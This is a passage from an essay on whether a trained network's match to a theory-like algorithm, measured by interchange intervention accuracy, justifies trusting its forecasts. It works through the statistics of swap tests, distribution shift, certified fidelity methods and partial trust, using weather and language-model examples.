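*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2023) argues that a network's opacity doesn't weaken a result if scientists treat the network's output as a hint and then establish the result by other means. Mathematicians, for example, used a network's predictions about knots to find a conjecture, which they then proved. The argument is convincing for discoveries, but a forecaster who has to decide today whether to issue a storm warning can't wait for an independent proof.

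Florian Boge's *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022) distinguishes ignorance of how a network works from ignorance of what it has learned from its data, and regards trained networks as instruments that can predict without explaining. Matching a network to a theory-like algorithm would reduce both kinds of ignorance by identifying the network's steps and giving its variables scientific names. But this would work only where scientists already have the right concepts, so a network that had discovered something new would remain as puzzling as before.

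Anyone who relies on a record alone must also decide which new cases it covers, a problem familiar from reliabilism. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with tests of whether someone can work out what another person believes. In one study GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children, but in another, small changes to the questions made language models do much worse. Psychologists can draw broad conclusions from a child's score because they have independent grounds for their assumptions about how children solve such problems. Those assumptions may be false for a language model, which could have learned patterns from published versions of the test. A weather network's record has the same limitation if the test years closely resemble the training years.

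This supports looking inside the network, but it doesn't show that theory is indispensable. A network might follow a dependable procedure that no theory describes, and researchers could learn from experiments how far to trust it. The case for theory is stronger where such experiments are impossible, as for next century's climate. Scientists can then judge which forecasts would be right only by using a theory they have good reason to extend that far. Even then, they may need the theory only outside the network. Engineers could run a simulation derived from the theory for many possible future climates and compare its outputs with the network's. This would test premise 4 whether or not the network computes its forecasts as the theory does.

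## How an imperfect match weakens the case for trust

Researchers have rarely found an exact match in a trained network, so the argument for trusting a network because it follows a theory usually has to rely on a score, such as an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95 per cent. Readers can conclude little from that score unless they know how the researchers chose the swaps and how the network's future inputs will differ from the tested ones.

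### Two rates of disagreement

The output disagreement rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm give different outputs. The swap disagreement rate is the share of interchange interventions after which their outputs differ, or 100 per cent minus the IIA. Only the first rate directly affects people who use a forecast, because making a forecast doesn't involve swapping internal states.

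Many interchange interventions can fail even when a network's outputs rarely disagree with the rule's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a weather network follows the humidity rule when a cell and its upwind neighbour are both dry or both humid, but departs from it in 40 per cent of cases when one is dry and the other humid. If these mixed pairs make up 1 per cent of past weather, the output disagreement rate is 0.4 per cent. Swapping the upwind humidity between random inputs might create a mixed pair half the time, so 20 per cent of swaps would fail and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 80 per cent. In a region where mixed pairs make up 30 per cent of the weather, the output disagreement rate rises to 12 per cent. The IIA did not predict either disagreement rate, but it gave a reason to doubt that the low rate would last, which the forecasts alone hardly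 did.

Real networks show similar gaps. The GPT-2 model that Li and colleagues trained on a logic task answered 99.7 per cent of test questions correctly, but the IIA for the final answer at one place in the network was about 0.78. Gemma 2 correctly answered over 98 per cent of the questions about lists of facts, but only 24 per cent of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions.

A low score can also mean that researchers tested the wrong variable or looked in the wrong place. Elsewhere in the same GPT-2 model, the final answer matched almost perfectly. A low IIA therefore removes a reason to expect agreement on new inputs, but it doesn't prove that the network will disagree. A high IIA can also mislead, as with the digit network that scored 99.47 per cent on swaps but got nearly every missing combination wrong.

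### What a thousand swaps can show

Suppose researchers test 1,000 random pairs of inputs and 950 of the swaps succeed. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a success rate p in n independent trials, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the interval runs from about 93.6 to 96.4 per cent. If all 1,000 swaps succeed, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which can't be right. It is better to ask how high the failure rate could be before seeing no failures would be surprising. If the failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in 1,000 swaps is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.3 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. Showing that fewer than one swap in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 swaps without a failure.

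These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Researchers could instead get 1,024 pairs by combining 32 inputs in every possible way. One input that the network handles badly could then spoil 63 pairs, the 32 where it is the base and the 31 others where it is the source. This sample would provide much weaker evidence than 1,000 separately drawn pairs.

Searching for the best score also creates bias, because the highest of many scores is especially likely to be too high by luck. If a team tests 32 layers at ten tokens each, it has 320 scores, and about 16 of their 95 per cent intervals will miss the true value. Testing the chosen alignment on fresh pairs removes this bias.

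The same arithmetic applies to the output disagreement rate if researchers test ordinary inputs instead of swaps. If they can run the algorithm, they should measure both rates, because the limits on what happens in use are calculated from the output rate.

### From the test to everyday use

A test result carries over to everyday use only to the extent that the two involve similar inputs. Divide the inputs into kinds, such as calm air and storms. Let pⱼ be the share of kind j in the test, qⱼ its share in use, and fⱼ the share of inputs of that kind on which the outputs disagree. If no kind is more than k times as common in use as in the test, then

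rate in use = Σ qⱼfⱼ ≤ k Σ pⱼfⱼ = k × rate in the test

With k at 20, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent in the test could rise to as much as 10 per cent in use. This happens if all the failures belong to one kind of input and that kind becomes 20 times as common. If the failures belong to a kind that becomes rarer, the rate falls. The bound also assumes that the network fails equally often on each kind in the test and in use. That may not hold for a category as broad as "storms" if future storms are stronger than past ones.

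If a kind of input never occurs in the test, no finite k exists and the test gives no bound. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how many errors such a test can miss. The team trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the number. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same type. When the team edited a single digit in a picture, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26 per cent of the time. Labels based on colour differed from the shape labels equally often, which suggests that the networks had learned to read colour.

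More pictures of the same type would not have helped. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two models fit all the data but disagree on some share of interventions, a method that learns only from the data has a worst-case expected error rate of at least half that share. For example, if the models disagree on 40 per cent of interventions, any set of predictions must differ from one of them on at least 20 per cent, and it is impossible to tell from the data which model is true.

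Simulations are a further difficulty because they feed each output back in as the next input. If a network departs from the algorithm on 0.5 per cent of steps and the errors are independent, it has about a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. In the weather example, where each step is 500 seconds, 100 steps cover less than 14 hours. For a 95 per cent chance of completing them without an error, the error rate per step must be about 0.05 per cent, and ruling out a higher rate would take roughly 5,800 tests with no errors.

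Errors in a real forecast would probably not be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult runs, more than 61 per cent of runs could be clean. Without the independence assumption, an error rate of 0.5 per cent at every step guarantees only that at least half the runs are clean. Testers must also measure that rate on states that arise throughout a run, since the states after 90 steps may differ from the starting states.

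One wrong step doesn't always ruin a forecast. With c at 0.5, the humidity rule splits a 1-gram error evenly between two cells, and later steps spread it further. A network that follows the rule would do the same. But the error may push the network into a state unlike any in the tests, where nobody knows whether it still follows the rule.

### A certificate for the score

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the statistical part of the problem. Researchers often watch a score while a test runs and stop when it looks good. This makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, because a score that varies by chance will eventually look good if they check often enough.

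The method requires researchers to state in advance which inputs they will draw, which interventions they will make and how they will score each result between 0 and 1. After every trial, it produces an interval for the true average score. If researchers choose a 95 per cent guarantee, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all these intervals contain the true average, however long the test runs. They can therefore use the results so far to decide when to stop, and the guarantee still holds.

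The simplest version allows this freedom by widening the usual interval. After 1,000 trials, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either side of the score, compared with 4.3 points for a similar interval with a fixed number of trials. A more efficient version is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a proposed value of the true average. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rejects every value against which the gambler has reached 20 units.

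Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they choose each one before seeing its result. They then give less weight to interventions they chose more often than the original mix would, so that the average still describes that mix. Some interventions must still come from the original mix to limit these weights. This limit works much like the bound k above, except that researchers can enforce it because they choose both distributions, while changes in the weather are outside their control.

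Asiaee tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits and on smaller networks made from it, each of which keeps only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial swapped a random selection of the remaining units between two pictures, in both the original and the smaller network, and compared their answers. The results for two smaller networks with 256 units show how much depends on the choice of interventions:

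| How the smaller network was made | IIA when each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped | IIA when each unit has a 50% chance | Trials to certify at least 90% in the milder test (simple version) | Trials (betting version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% | 1,219 | 93 |

None of the smaller networks was certified at 90 per cent in the harsher test. Someone who heard only that a network had a certified IIA of at least 90 per cent would not know that swapping more units lowered it to 56 or 69 per cent.

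The certificates are also modest compared with what long simulations require. Even for an identical copy of the network, which never fails, the betting version needed 125 trials to certify an IIA of at least 95 per cent. Concentrating on likely failures didn't reduce the number of trials. In one comparison, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 3,800 trials to certify a match, while random sampling needed 1,217. The gap was smaller when exposing a poor match, with medians of 118 trials for that sampler and 88 for random sampling.

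In a second experiment, on the name task in GPT-2, Asiaee restored the normal values of a few attention heads in a corrupted sentence and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Restoring a set of three heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the preference, and restoring a set of thirteen recovered 97.2 per cent. These close scores support the claim that the three heads matter but give little reason to prefer the larger set as an explanation.

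These results show that the statistics work and are practical to use, but not that a network follows a theory, because the simpler models in the digit experiment were smaller networks rather than theory-like algorithms. Asiaee also acknowledges that the method can't determine whether a score measures the right thing. For example, a parasite feature that passes nearly every swap would receive an excellent certificate.

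Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a different type of certificate. They start with a list of candidate models and repeatedly make an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, discarding those that predict the wrong result. They stop when no allowed intervention below a certain cost can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was on the list, every remaining candidate then agrees with it on all allowed interventions below that cost, including untried ones. For their digit networks, this took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

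This guarantee covers untested interventions, which testing a sample can't do without a further assumption. But each certificate applies to only one picture, and it depends on the list of candidates including the true one. A search for a theory-like algorithm would have the same weakness if it considered only Newton's and Kepler's methods and the network used neither.

### Is there anything like a finer grid?

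Simulations are approximate too, yet modellers trust many of them. In good cases, they know how the numerical error changes with a setting they control. For the humidity rule, halving both the cell size and the time step halves the error, as long as the humidity varies smoothly.

This lets modellers estimate the error without knowing the true solution. Suppose a run with cells of 10 kilometres gives a peak humidity of 11.2 grams, and a run with cells of 5 kilometres gives 11.6. If halving the cell size halves the error, the finer run has removed 0.4 grams of error and another 0.4 remains, so the true peak is about 12.0. Cells of 2.5 kilometres should then give about 11.8. If they give 11.3, the modeller knows something is wrong.

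Doing the same for a network would require a setting that brings the network closer to the algorithm at a known rate. Running more test swaps makes the estimate of the mismatch more precise but doesn't reduce the mismatch itself. Four times as many swaps halves the width of the interval around the estimate.

Researchers can also make the description more detailed. In Asiaee's milder test, the smaller networks disagreed with the original less often when they kept more of its units:

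| Units kept, of 512 | Disagreement after removing the units that vary least | Disagreement after merging units |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 7.1% |
| 128 | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 256 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 384 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

The rates fall too irregularly to predict the next row. In the first column, doubling the units from 32 to 64 cuts the rate by about a quarter, while doubling them from 128 to 256 cuts it by seven eighths. A third method, which set units to zero, matched only about 10 per cent of the time with 384 units, no better than guessing among ten digits. Keeping more units also brings the description closer to whatever the network computes, not necessarily to the theory, whereas a finer grid brings a program closer to the theory's equations.

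Giving each variable more coordinates in distributed alignment search (DAS) also raises the score without changing the network.

The closest counterpart is interchange intervention training, because it changes the network rather than the description. More training, more kinds of swap or a larger network might each reduce the mismatch. If engineers found that the swap disagreement rate halved each time they doubled the number of training swaps, they would have something like a convergence test. But they would know that rate only from observation, whereas the rate for the humidity rule follows from the rule itself. None of the training studies described here established such a rate. In the digit experiment, the network that did far better on the missing combinations had a slightly lower IIA.

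A grid error of 0.4 grams is also a small mistake in a quantity, whereas an IIA of 95 per cent gives only the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, and the mistakes on the rest may be huge. For networks that output numbers, researchers can follow the modeller's practice more closely by reporting the largest difference and where it occurred, along with the share of failures.

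### When the network predicts better than the theory

Engineers would often choose a trained network because it predicts better than the numerical method. This advantage rules out an exact match with the method. If the method correctly forecasts whether it will rain on 90 per cent of days and the network does so on 95 per cent, then on at least 5 per cent of days the network is right and the method is wrong, so their outputs differ at least that often. Evidence for the theory can support the forecasts on which the two agree, but the network's extra accuracy needs some other support.

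The improvement could have several causes, some of which justify more trust than others. The network may solve the theory's equations more accurately than the algorithm does. The algorithm's humidity rule smears moisture across the grid in a way that real air does not, and a network trained on observations could learn to avoid this. It would then score worse against the algorithm because it is closer to the theory. Engineers could check this by running the algorithm on finer and finer grids. If the disagreement shrinks, the network was probably following the same equations more accurately than the coarse algorithm, and the theory supports its improvement.

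Alternatively, the network may use the algorithm's variables but have a better rule for something the theory doesn't specify, such as the link between humidity and cloud. Past observations support that rule, as they do a modeller's tuned parameter.

The gain may also come from the part of the network that the mapping leaves out. For example, that part might identify the weather station and store the fact that fog there usually clears by ten. This would improve forecasts while the local pattern lasted, but the theory gives no reason to expect the pattern to survive a change of climate, or even a new reservoir nearby.

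In language models, the remainder can contain useful information. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the remainder alone to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the probes scored between 0.60 and 0.86 on the five original tasks, where 0.5 is guessing. On the name task, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54 when the names changed from American to Chinese, but it held steady when the team reworded the sentences. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. However, Huang and colleagues also note that in practice parts of the input outside the algorithm affect a model's output to varying degrees.

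To find out whether a gain comes from the remainder, engineers could keep the algorithm's variables at their values for today's weather and replace the remainder's values with those from other days. If accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the gain probably came from the remainder. This test has the same weaknesses as the earlier remainder tests.

Leaving the remainder out of a test can invalidate its certificates as well as its score. In some of the networks that Khanzadeh and colleagues studied, information bypassed a unit on which every candidate model relied, so certificates about interventions on that unit could be wrong without any sign of error. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the wrong certificates.

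A forecaster can still use the improvement without theoretical support if the numerical method is fast enough to run alongside the network. The forecaster accepts the network's humidity only when it is within, say, 0.5 grams of the method's, so the accepted value can't be more than 0.5 grams further from the truth than the method's. This rule keeps small improvements but rejects larger differences, which might have been the most valuable improvements or the worst errors.

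### Partial trust or none

A strict critic could argue that an inexact match transfers no trust from the theory at all. On this view, a network that fails some swaps carries out a different procedure that resembles the algorithm on most of the tested cases, and evidence for the theory isn't evidence about that procedure. Saulus and colleagues make a related point about a network trained to test divisibility. Its low agreement with some of the expected concepts might mean that it uses a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Within that range, its answers would look like those of the correct method.

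The critic is right that resemblance is not enough, but requiring a perfect match would remove the theory's support from nearly every simulation. The humidity rule doesn't exactly solve its equation either, and artificial viscosity contradicts the equations it helps to solve. Modellers still rely on the theory in these cases because they can say where the program departs from it and by how much.

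Pîslar and colleagues, who describe one network with several algorithms, give reason to doubt that IIA works as a graded scale of trust, on which a network scoring 95 per cent deserves slightly less trust than one scoring 100. They ask whether an analysis in which 70 per cent of swaps succeed is mostly right or completely misleading. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 to work out the truth of short logical formulas, with 64 possible inputs, and compared algorithms with different intermediate variables. When they required an IIA of only 80 per cent, every algorithm could account for all the inputs, so a score at that level gave no reason to prefer one of them.

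When no failures were allowed, a single algorithm covered at most about half of the inputs. Combining two algorithms, each for its own share of the inputs, raised coverage to 75 per cent in one case and 88 per cent in another.

This suggests trusting the match only on the inputs where it holds, rather than scoring the whole network. The idea goes back to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which took 1,000 examples of reasoning about sentences and looked for the largest group in which every swap between two members succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider that standard too rigid, since a single failed swap keeps two examples from belonging to the same group. However, a small set of inputs with no known failures may justify more trust than a large one whose failures haven't been located.

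If 50 of 1,000 swaps fail and all 50 involve storms, a forecaster can rely on the match in calm air and use the numerical method in storms.

Trust limited to a region of inputs works only if people can tell whether a new input belongs to that region. The logic experiment doesn't test this, because its graph already contained all 64 possible inputs. Li and colleagues tested it for Gemma 2, and the classifier using the model's internal features did better than the rule based on a fact's position in the list. But the classifier is another trained component that may fail on unfamiliar inputs, while anyone can read the rule and see when it applies.

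A region chosen because the match looked good there also needs a fresh test. A forecaster who limits the claim to calm air after seeing the 50 failures should draw another 1,000 pairs in calm air. If none fails, the swap disagreement rate there is probably below about 0.3 per cent. The network's ordinary outputs need a similar test before anyone uses that figure as an error rate.

Theory can help to define the region where the humidity rule works. If that region is "air that moves less than one cell per step", a physicist can explain why the rule should work there and check whether tomorrow's weather qualifies. But if the region is a cluster in the network's internal state that nobody can describe, users can judge how far it extends only from past tests.
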